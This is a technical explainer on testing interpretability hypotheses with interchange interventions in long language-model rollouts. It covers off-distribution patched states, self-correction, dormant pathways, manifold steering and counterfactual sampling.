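# Off-distribution states and self-correction after interventions in long language-model rollouts

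## What does an interchange intervention test in a computation that runs over many steps?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what such networks compute internally, often test an explanation by intervening. They change something inside a running model, or in its text, and check whether the model then does what the explanation predicts. Much of the early work used tasks with a single answer, such as classifying a pair of sentences. Current models often work through a problem over hundreds of steps before they answer, and the prediction can then fail even if the explanation is right. The change may push later steps into states that the model would rarely or never reach undisturbed (off-distribution states), or the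 model may return to its earlier course (self-correction).

### How an early step reaches a later one

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding, for example, always picks the most probable one. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again. This process is called autoregressive generation, and one complete run is called a rollout.

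Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer has a vector of numbers for each token position and passes it up through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives the state $h$ at position $i$ after layer $l$ as two additions (some rescaling of the inputs left aside):

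$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_{\leq i}^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(a_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Only attention brings in information from other positions, and the subscript $\leq i$ means that attention at position $i$ can read only from that position and earlier ones. Every layer turns each position's vector into a key and a value. Attention at a later position compares that position's query vector with the keys and sums the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Keys and values at earlier positions stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in the key-value cache instead of computing them again.

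An early step can influence a later one in two ways. The token it emits is fed back into the first layer as input, and later steps also attend to its cached states, which hold far more information than the token.

*State over Tokens* (2025) treats the written tokens as the state of the computation in the computer science sense, so altering them changes the later computation. On this view, the tokens need to hold only what the next step requires, and different computations can produce the same token. For example, a written "12" may come from adding numbers or from guessing, and the token alone doesn't give a later step that information.

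The second route, through the cache, is harder to see, and experimenters have to hold the text fixed to isolate it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added a vector representing a concept to a model's middle layers while the model built the cache for the first turn of a conversation. It then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a thought. The first reply was already fixed, so the model could not infer the injection from its own odd wording, and any detection had to rely on the cache. *SCIT* (2026) tested models that reason in hidden vectors rather than in words. In models about the size of GPT-2, swapping cached values in the middle-to-late layers between two matched problems transferred the other problem's answer, while swapping the current hidden vector alone had a weak effect. On some other tasks and in a larger model, the effect appeared elsewhere or not at all,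 so the location does not generalise. Still, the result shows that patching a single current state may miss information that later steps use.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) describe a limit on the cached route in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. Attention in one layer reads the outputs of the layer below. If each step updates a quantity from its previous value, the new value must therefore be computed at least one layer higher than the old one, so a model with 40 layers can make only about 40 updates. Writing the value out as a token removes this limit, because the model reads the token back in at the bottom layer. A quantity that is updated over hundreds of steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point, unless the model recomputes it from the input each time.

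### The high-level model and the swap

To test an explanation, a researcher first states it as a high-level model, which is a simple algorithm with named variables and a rule for computing each variable from the others. The researcher then proposes an alignment, which is a hypothesis about which part of the network holds each variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where".

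*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard theory of interchange interventions. An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the value of the part thought to hold a variable from the high-level model. They then run the network on the base and overwrite the same part with the recorded value. Finally, they make the corresponding change in the high-level model, where the result is known in advance, and compare the two results.

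Their worked example is a task about two pairs of shapes, in which the right output is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. On the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is False. The intervention replaces the result for the first pair with its value on another input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair does not match. Both results are now false, so the algorithm outputs True. A network that implements the algorithm should also switch to True under the corresponding intervention, even though the first pair in its input still matches.

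Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{i}\sim\mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}^{\mathrm{Out}}_{\mathcal{H}}}(\tau^{\pi}(\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{i}})) = \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}^{\mathrm{Out}}_{\mathcal{H}}}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega^{\pi}(\mathbf{i})})\big]\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model, and $\mathbf{i}$ is an intervention drawn from a distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over interventions that have a counterpart in the high-level model. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{i}}$ is the network with the intervention applied. The map $\omega^{\pi}$ translates the intervention into a setting of a high-level variable, and $\tau^{\pi}$ translates the network's state into values of the high-level variables. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two sides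 agree and 0 otherwise.

$\mathrm{Proj}$, which discards everything except the output variables, matters most for long computations. The exact relation that IIA approximates is stricter because it requires the translated network and the high-level model to agree on all variables, including intermediate ones, after every allowed intervention. Muratore and Mathis (2026) also stress in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the score uses only the high-level model's answer under the intervention. How much of an explanation IIA tests therefore depends on what the experimenter counts as output.

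The experimenter must also choose the alignment, and distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, motivate it with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "A and B" correctly on every input. Aligning each neuron with one argument fails because the weights rotate the two arguments by 20 degrees, which mixes both into each neuron. On the input (0, 1), the high-level model predicts True once the first argument takes its value from (1, 1), but giving the first neuron its value from (1, 1) leaves the network's output at −0.26, which counts as False. If the experimenter rotates the hidden vector back, swaps the first coordinate and undoes the rotation, the output is 0.08, which counts as True. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and learns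 such a rotation by gradient descent, so that swaps have the effects the high-level model predicts. In the notation of Muratore and Mathis, the patched state is $h_{b\leftarrow s} = \pi h_s + (I-\pi)h_b$, where $\pi$ projects onto the learned subspace, so the base keeps everything outside it. On the shape-matching task, DAS reached an IIA of up to 1.00, compared with at most 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. The experimenter sets the size of the subspace in the original method, while Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it. The patched state combines parts of two runs, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that such combinations often fall outside the distribution of states the network normally produces.

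### The same test, unrolled in time

Suppose a model has to add 5, 4, 3, 6 and 2, and writes the total after each number: 5, 9, 12, 18, 20. According to the explanation, it carries a running total. As a high-level model this is one variable per step,

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

where $x_t$ is the number that arrives at step $t$. For a source, take a second run whose list begins 9, 4, 7, so that its total after three steps is 20. The experimenter copies the part of the state that supposedly holds the total from step 3 of the second run into step 3 of the first. The total there changes from 12 to 20, and the list in the prompt stays as it was. The explanation now predicts 20 + 6 = 26 at step 4 and 26 + 2 = 28 at step 5.

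One swap therefore yields a prediction about every later step, whereas the shape-matching task had only one output to check. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the same setup for models that reason in hidden vectors. Replacing the state at one step and letting the model compute the later steps from it produces a whole counterfactual trajectory, ending in the final answer.

The theory allows both readings. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeated passes, as a causal model with a separate row of variables for each pass. They then simplify the model in stages until only the unsorted input and the sorted output remain. Both descriptions are correct, but the shorter one leaves out the passes. Similarly, an experimenter who swaps the running total $S_3$ and scores only the final answer tests the effect of $S_3$ on that answer, but does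 not examine $S_4$.

A further difficulty is that a transformer can reread earlier tokens. The equation for $S_t$ has only two inputs, the previous total and the new number. Older recurrent networks work the same way, carrying all their information about the past in one state vector that is updated at each step. A transformer at step 4 can still read the 5, the 4 and the 3 in the prompt, as well as the totals it has already written. The swap overwrites one copy of the information, but the transformer can recompute it from those tokens. Grant, Goodman and McClelland saw this contrast in a counting task, where recurrent networks carried a count from step to step and small transformers counted the tokens again each time.

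A patch at one layer changes only some of the cached states at that position. If it replaces the residual stream at layer 20, the keys and values in the layers above 20 come from the new state, while those in the lower layers still come from the old one. Whether the text also changes depends on timing. If the experimenter patches before the model has written its third total, the model may write "20", and both the text and the cached states then carry the change. If the patch comes afterwards, the text still says "12" while some of the cached states correspond to 20. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports a related effect in a lookup task where the model had to state each intermediate result. Once the continuation had read the stated step, the content of later layers no longer affected the outcome.

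### Four outcomes

Whatever the site and the timing, the rollout after the swap can go one of four ways.

| Outcome | Step 4 | Step 5 | Scored on step 4 alone | Scored on the final answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | 26 | 28 | match | match |
| Recomputed | 18 | 20 | miss | miss |
| Corrected later | 26 | 20 | match | miss |
| Derailed | any other pair | any other pair | usually a miss | usually a miss |

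In the carried case, the model adds 6 and then 2 to the swapped total, as the explanation predicts. In the recomputed case, step 4 derives the total again from the list instead of using the swapped one. A corrected run uses the swapped total once, writes 26, and then returns to 20. It may go over the list again first, or make the correction without comment. A derailed run produces numbers that neither total explains, such as 31 and 7, or stops adding.

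Testing only the final answer does not distinguish the recomputed run from the corrected one, because both end in 20 and count as failures. When the model recomputes, step 4 does not depend on the patched state. This is evidence against the claim that the model carries its total there, though it may hold a second copy elsewhere. When the model corrects itself later, step 4 does depend on that state and changes by exactly the predicted amount. An experimenter who records only the final answer would wrongly count the corrected run as a refutation.

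Scoring only step 4 has the opposite weakness, because it cannot distinguish the carried run from the corrected one. This design is still common. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) patched hidden states in multi-step arithmetic, had the model generate only the target token, and forced the rest of the context. Forcing the text, also called teacher forcing, prevents the model from generating different text between the patch and the measurement, which would confound the result. It also prevents any later correction, so the result applies to one step and does not show how a free rollout would continue.

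*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows how much an intervention's score on one step can differ from its score on the complete answer. The paper studies sums that a model writes out digit by digit. Swapping the carry made the model favour the digit predicted by the new carry in 42.2% of cases, but the model never produced the complete answer that the swap predicts. The one-step effect is modest, so this is hardly evidence that later steps obscured a sound explanation. Still, a reader who saw only one of the scores would judge the swap's effect very differently from a reader who saw only the other.

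The remedy is to score the whole rollout. Grant, Goodman and McClelland count a trial as correct only if the model gets right every later token that the task determines, and Muratore and Mathis define IIA over a greedy rollout of $n$ tokens. Such a score can't exceed the score at the worst single step, and it falls quickly with length. If each of 200 steps agreed with the prediction 99% of the time and the misses were independent, only about 13% of rollouts would agree throughout. The patch doesn't cause all of these misses, because models also make mistakes without intervention. When base and source are the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary task accuracy, which provides a baseline for those mistakes. Interpreting a low score for the whole rollout requires both that baseline and the separate scores for each step, which show where the runs departed from the prediction.

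The choice of numbers also matters. In the running example, the swapped-in total, 20, equals the undisturbed final answer, so a model that merely repeated the patched value would give the same answer as an undisturbed run. The lookup experiment in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* avoids some of this ambiguity. Each problem has two to six hops, and every hop has a counterfactual fact with its own implied final answer. A program rederived the original and counterfactual answers from the finished text, and all 1,000 checks passed.

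## Why does a patched state fall outside what the model normally produces?

An interchange intervention is informative about a network only if the patched network still works in its usual way. Grant and colleagues point out that researchers often don't test this assumption, and that some patching experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. An interchange intervention can also create a combination that no real run produces, even though each part of the patched state comes from a real run.

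### Mixing two natural states

The simplest proof uses a disc. Suppose the states that a network produces for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take a source state $c+u$ and a base state $c+v$, and build a patched state from the first coordinate of the source and the second coordinate of the base:

$$\hat h = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \|\hat h - c\|^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

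This sum can exceed $r^2$. For example, if $u=(r,0)$ and $v=(0,r)$, both original states lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched state $(r,r)$ is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, about 41% further out.

The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are, which depends heavily on the shape of the natural states. If the states are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of random pairs give a point outside it. If they lie only on the circle around the disc, almost every pair gives a point off the circle. In language models, the shape is often curved.

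Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that a set of states contains all mixtures of its members' coordinates only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. A convex set meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. DAS swaps coordinates after a rotation, so the same condition applies to the rotated axes. For a patched state to stay within the set, the swapped variable therefore has to vary independently of everything else in the state. A running total doesn't, because it depends on the numbers already added. In the example with the list 5, 4, 3, 6, 2, the state at step 3 may hold both the total, 12, and traces of the first three numbers. Swapping in a total of 20 would then pair those numbers with a total they never have.

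### How far real patches land from natural states

Grant and colleagues measured divergence from natural activations for three common methods in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds a fixed vector, the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 contexts from a task about which attribute belongs to which entity. Sparse autoencoders are networks that reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For these, they compared 2,000 reconstructed activations with natural ones, without swapping any. For Boundless DAS, they used 1,000 patched vectors.

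Their main metric is the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), the smallest average distance over which one has to move the points of one cloud to turn it into another:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(\mathcal{H},\hat{\mathcal{H}}) = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\|h_i-\hat h_j\|$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total mass that moves from natural state $h_i$ to patched state $\hat h_j$. Two samples of natural states also differ a little by chance, so the baseline is the distance between the natural sample and the patched vectors' natural counterparts. A counterpart is a natural state that the patched vector should imitate, such as one from an input where the variable really has the new value. All three methods produced distances above this baseline, even though earlier work had reported high behavioural accuracy for such interventions. A high IIA is therefore no evidence that the patched states are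 natural.

EMD is a rough guide to divergence. The team chose layer 10 for the mean-difference plot because that layer had the lowest EMD, but noted that EMD did not always match how far apart the two clouds looked. The team also stressed that divergence alone does not invalidate a method or its conclusions.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence makes no difference to what the network computes next. If the next operation multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, then adding any vector $v$ with $Wv=0$ leaves the result unchanged. Such vectors form the null-space of $W$. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation $\psi$ and any set $X$ of states, and call the result the behavioural null-space:

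$$\mathcal{N}(\psi,X)=\{v : \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all } x\in X\}$$

In one synthetic case, a variable $b$ affects the output only through its sign, while its size varies with another variable $a$. For example, $b$ might be 1 when $a$ is low and 3 when $a$ is high. Copying the value of $b$ from a low-$a$ run into a high-$a$ run creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but $b$ is still positive, so the output stays the same. This divergence is harmless if the claim is only about which directions affect the output.

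Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive for natural states in a given context but influences behaviour under the intervention. One example is a network with four inputs and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The network classifies a state as class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. Its natural class-A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and its natural class-B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit adds the first two inputs and subtracts the other two, so it outputs zero for all four states.

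The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the third unit output 0.5 while the other two output 0. The answer switches to A, as intended, but through a unit that plays no part in recognising class A. Adding the same vector to the second class-B state also switches the answer, but through the first unit, which does respond to a natural class-A state. The output is "class A" both times, so the experimenter can't tell from it which unit caused the switch.

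As a check, Grant and colleagues project the patched state onto the convex hull of the class-A states, the set of all their weighted averages. In the first case, this turns off the third unit and the answer is no longer A. But the projection also removes the switch in the second case, where no hidden pathway was active. Both patched states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two class-A states, which the network does not classify as A.

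A dormant behavioural change is a harmful effect that appears only in some contexts. The paper illustrates this by adding a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. For the first patched state, the network answers A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. No natural state in the example gives C at a context value below 1. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would see the patch work without side effects. In a long rollout, the context changes with every token, so a patch that looks harmless at the first token may have a different effect later.

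How harmful a divergence is also depends on the claim a researcher is making. In the example, "adding this vector makes the network answer A" is true, but "the network normally recognises class A by this route" is false for the first patched state. A change that has no effect on a layer's output may still mislead someone studying individual weights inside the layer. Researchers sometimes want such a change, because testing whether a direction is inert requires moving a state along it.

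### Dormant directions and the dispute over "illusions"

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one way a patch can open a hidden pathway. Patching along a direction works only if the value along that direction differs between the two inputs and affects the output. They showed that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts. The "causally disconnected" part differs between the inputs but has no effect on later components. The "dormant" part could change the output but has almost the same value on all natural inputs.

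One toy network from the literature turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose we take the hidden state from a run with $x=1$ and replace its component along the diagonal between the first two values with the component from a run with $x=5$. The hidden state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is 5, the same as if we had replaced the third value with 5. But the network never produces this state on its own, because the second value is zero for every input.

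Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had traced how the model passes on the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. They nevertheless used DAS to find a direction in that MLP, and another in the residual stream after the same layer. They scored each patch by the percentage by which it reduced the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one. A score above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

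| What the experimenter patches | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a "disconnected" part of the direction, which cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole activation has a slight opposite effect. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of this layer's hidden activation have no effect on its output, so many directions can contain such a part. A DAS direction could even have a stronger effect after the team replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part changed little, but the comparison is less exact because "disconnected" there refers only to three attention heads known to matter for the task.

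In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, agree that such directions are common. They reject the word "illusion" and regard the directions as reflecting how networks distribute information. They also apply the check from the table's last row to the third value of the toy network, which does carry the signal. With $x=1$ and $x'=5$, removing the disconnected part cuts the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the check would reject a correct explanation.

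That figure depends on a scaling choice. Removing part of a vector shortens it, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, and at that length the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues predict in a footnote to their reply that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller. The misleading direction also gives 5, because the network's single output number depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works, and the GPT-2 results are better evidence.

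The reply's objections to those results are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of the problems. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the percentage score can be large even when behaviour stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often carry the same signal, so three shifts of this size would reliably change the answer.

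A second experiment, on factual recall, used directions that were each fitted to a single pair of facts. The reply objects that such a direction supports only a dummy explanation, "return the source's answer". In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who signed the reply, also co-authored that version. Overfitting is a weaker objection to the GPT-2 Small result, because the team measured it on names and sentence templates not used in training.

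The reply wrongly claims that interchange interventions stay "by construction" within the set of states that inputs can produce. That is true of swapping a whole state, but the state (3, 2, 1) in the toy network is a counterexample for partial swaps. Christopher Potts, another author of the reply, later co-wrote the paper in which Grant and colleagues prove and measure the opposite of the reply's claim.

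### Training the patch to stay close

DAS chooses a rotation by the outputs that follow each swap, so nothing in its training keeps the patched state near natural ones. Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss. For each swap, they look for natural states in which all variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average them into a target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$. The loss is

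$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac12\,\|\hat h-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|^2-\tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{\mathrm{CL}}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|}$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. The total training loss is $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$.

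In the Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ lowered the earth mover's distance (EMD) without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The task uses continuous quantities and the dataset seldom contained a suitable natural state, so the team had to generate an extra input for each swap.

The other tests used synthetic vectors with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise, which a small network sorted into ten classes. A version of the loss that acts only on the causal directions entirely replaced the usual DAS loss. It reduced the EMD along the two meaningful coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was above 99% with both losses. It also did better when an alignment trained on one group of classes was tested on another group with different spacing. Across 30 trained alignments, divergence in training accounted for 73%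 of the variance in IIA on the new group.

These results are encouraging, but the gain in transfer was found only with synthetic data, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. The target is also an average, and their class-A example shows that a network may process the average of two natural states quite differently from either one.

### Following the curve instead of a straight line

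Averages and straight lines are most misleading where the natural states lie on a curve. The evidence comes mainly from work on steering, which changes activations to push a model's behaviour towards a target, usually by adding a multiple of a fixed vector. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of steering in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Stronger steering increased the models' preference for the target concept up to a point, but made coherent, on-task text less likely. They attribute this loss to states leaving the natural range. But they assume this link and fit curves to the outputs, so their results do not measure how far the states moved.

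In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer. The averages for the seven days form a loop in calendar order. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through them, then compared moving the activation from one day to another along the curve with moving it in a straight line. Along the curve, probability shifted steadily from each day to the next. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

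The model's output probabilities strayed less from its natural ones along the curve than along the straight path. Added up along each path, the deviation was 0.93 on the straight path and 0.34 on the curve for weekdays, and 13.49 and 5.21 for a task about people's ages. Over four tasks, the straight path's total was on average 2.8 times the curve's.

They also worked backwards from a natural sequence of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths matched the curve better than the straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. The match was much looser for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

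Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in Llama-3.2-1B in *The Shape of Beliefs*. After about 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the model predicts further numbers with roughly the right mean and spread. Steering its state in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 also inflated the spread of its predictions along the way. The spread stayed close to its original value when the steering followed the curve of natural states.

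These experiments don't show everything that an interchange test on a long computation needs. Both teams knew the order of their concepts in advance and measured only the next-token distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues also note that they manipulated the answer itself, never an intermediate quantity. A running total at step 3 is an intermediate quantity, and its effects extend over many tokens.

### An ordinary state in the wrong context

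A state can lie exactly on the curve of natural states and still not fit the run that receives it. Suppose an experimenter copies the whole residual stream at step 3 from a run with the list 9, 4, 7 into a run with the list 5, 4, 3. The copied state came from a real run, so it would not look unusual when compared with a large sample of natural states. But the receiving prompt still lists 5, 4 and 3, the text still contains the totals 5 and 9, and the cached keys and values at those positions match them. At step 4 the model can attend to all of this, so it combines a total of 20 with a history that adds up to 12.

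The probability $p(\hat h_t)$ may be high while $p(\hat h_t \mid c_t)$ is low, where $c_t$ is the text and cached states up to that point. Apart from rounding, a transformer is deterministic, so the exact text fixes one state at each position and layer, and any other state has a conditional probability of zero. A workable comparison instead uses natural states from contexts that match in the respects later steps could use. For the running total, the best match would be runs in which the model itself added 5, 4 and 3 and got 20. If the model never makes that mistake, there is no natural case to compare with the patched one.

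This argument follows from how transformers work, but none of the experiments above measured how well a patched state fits the cache of its new run. The argument is compatible with the definitions of Grant and colleagues, who call a state divergent if it falls outside the natural range for its intended class. In their example of a dormant change, whether a patch is benign depends on the context. In a rollout, the cached states could be that context at every later step.

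The states that are typical also change along a sequence. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched the mean to 700, keeping the same spread. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. A state that encodes a mean of 700 with the correct spread is typical late in the sequence, but not immediately after the switch. Comparing a patched state with states pooled from all positions would miss this difference.

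Experimenters can reduce the conflict by choosing the source carefully. The list 5, 4, 11 also reaches 20 and shares its first two numbers and the written totals 5 and 9 with the original run, so only the third number disagrees. They can't remove the conflict entirely, because the test depends on it. If the original list also added up to 20, a model that carried the total forward would give the same answer as one that added the list again. Editing the written totals to match the patch only moves the conflict into the text, which may then contain words the model would not have produced.

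Researchers can vary the size of the conflict, though. If the model carries 20 forward when the source is 5, 4, 11 but produces nonsense when the source is 9, 4, 7, the failure is more likely due to the mismatch than to a wrong explanation.

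## Does one change grow, fade or persist over the later steps?

A patch changes one state at one step, and its effect on the rest of the rollout depends on how later steps use that state. This effect is harder to measure than a change in a single answer, because the patched and unpatched runs soon have different text in their contexts, and two sampled runs differ even without a patch.

### Free and forced continuations

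Let $Z_{t+k}$ be something the experimenter reads off the text $k$ steps after a patch at step $t$, such as the total written there. The total effect of the patch compares runs that continue freely:

$$\mathrm{TE}_k=\Pr(Z_{t+k}=z\mid\text{patch})-\Pr(Z_{t+k}=z\mid\text{no patch})$$

This measures how much the patch changes what the model ends up writing. It includes effects through every route from the patch to the later step, and any correction along the way.

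The teacher-forced effect holds the text fixed. The experimenter takes the text $y$ of an unpatched run, feeds it to the model with and without the patch, and compares the predictions for the next token:

$$\mathrm{TF}_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t+k},\text{patch})\;\|\;p(\cdot\mid y_{<t+k})\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Both runs read identical tokens, so any difference must come through the cached states. The divergence therefore measures whether a later step still uses the patched state directly.

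The two effects can be very different. Take the list 5, 4, 3, 6, 2 again, and suppose the experimenter swaps in a total of 20 just before the model writes its third total. In a free run the model may write 20, 26, 28, which is a large total effect. When the original text is forced, the third total is still 12, and the model may predict 18 next, as it would have without the swap. The change then depends on the written total, and the cached states add little. Conversely, a patch may shift the probabilities at many later steps without ever changing the most likely token, so a greedy rollout stays the same word for word.

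Text and cached states can interact, so subtracting one effect from the other does not isolate the effect of the text. To test the text by itself, the experimenter does a third run without the patch and feeds the model what the patched run wrote. If the unpatched model also continues "20" with "26", the written total was sufficient to produce that continuation. Forcing the original text creates a mismatch between text and state, because a model whose state holds 20 would rarely write 12.

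The choice of what to score also matters. A run that writes 31 and then 33 has both totals wrong, but it has added the 2 correctly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates these two measures by scoring each update regardless of whether the previous value was right. Applied to a patched rollout, such a score would show whether the model still adds correctly after its total departs from the predicted one.

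### Why two runs differ without a patch

Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4. Two independent samples disagree 48% of the time. If a patch raises A's probability to 0.7, a patched and an unpatched sample disagree 46% of the time. Averaged over many runs, the patch clearly makes A ten percentage points more common, but a single pair of runs gives almost no evidence of this effect.

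Two groups working independently, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, addressed this by reusing the same randomness in both runs. They write sampling as a fixed rule plus noise:

$$y_t=\arg\max_v\,\big[\log p_t(v)+u_t(v)\big],\qquad u_t(v)=-\log(-\log r_t(v))$$

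Each $r_t(v)$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The resulting $u_t(v)$ follows a Gumbel distribution, so the rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The experimenter reuses the noise from the original run with the patched probabilities.

Suppose the noise is 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. With the original probabilities, A scores log(0.6) + 0.5 = −0.01 and B scores log(0.4) + 0.7 = −0.22, so the model writes A. If a patch raises A's probability to 0.7, the scores are 0.14 and −0.50, and the model still writes A. If a patch lowers it to 0.5, the scores are −0.19 and 0.01, and the model writes B. With this noise, the run switches to B when A's probability falls below about 0.55. Over all possible noise values, the patch from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the token in 10% of cases, while without a patch the two runs are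 identical.

The example also shows a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the original run chose $v$, and the patch multiplies the probability of $v$ by at least as much as that of another token $w$. Then the patched run cannot choose $w$, because $v$ already had the higher score and the patch adds at least as much to $v$'s score as to $w$'s.

Using Gumbel noise is an assumption about the sampler, and no amount of output can confirm it, because other samplers produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. For example, a sampler could lay tokens A, B and C end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with lengths equal to their probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and draw a random point. A draw of 0.35 gives B. If a patch changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same draw gives A, although A and B grew by the same factor. Gumbel noise would have kept B. Ravfogel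 and colleagues justify their choice of Gumbel noise by precedent in the study of human decisions, and call it one of several natural options.

The choice of sampler is not critical for most interchange experiments. The average total effect is the same under any correct sampler, because each run, taken alone, is still an ordinary sample from the model. Sharing the noise between runs reduces the estimate's variance. The stability assumption is essential only for claims about an individual run, such as "this rollout would have ended in 28".

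Some practical points decide whether the method works at all:

- Setting the same random seed is not enough if the edited run starts from a longer input, because the random numbers then fall on different tokens. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every step.
- Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens. A token that the cut-off excluded in the original run can enter in the patched run with a high noise value, which breaks the stability guarantee.
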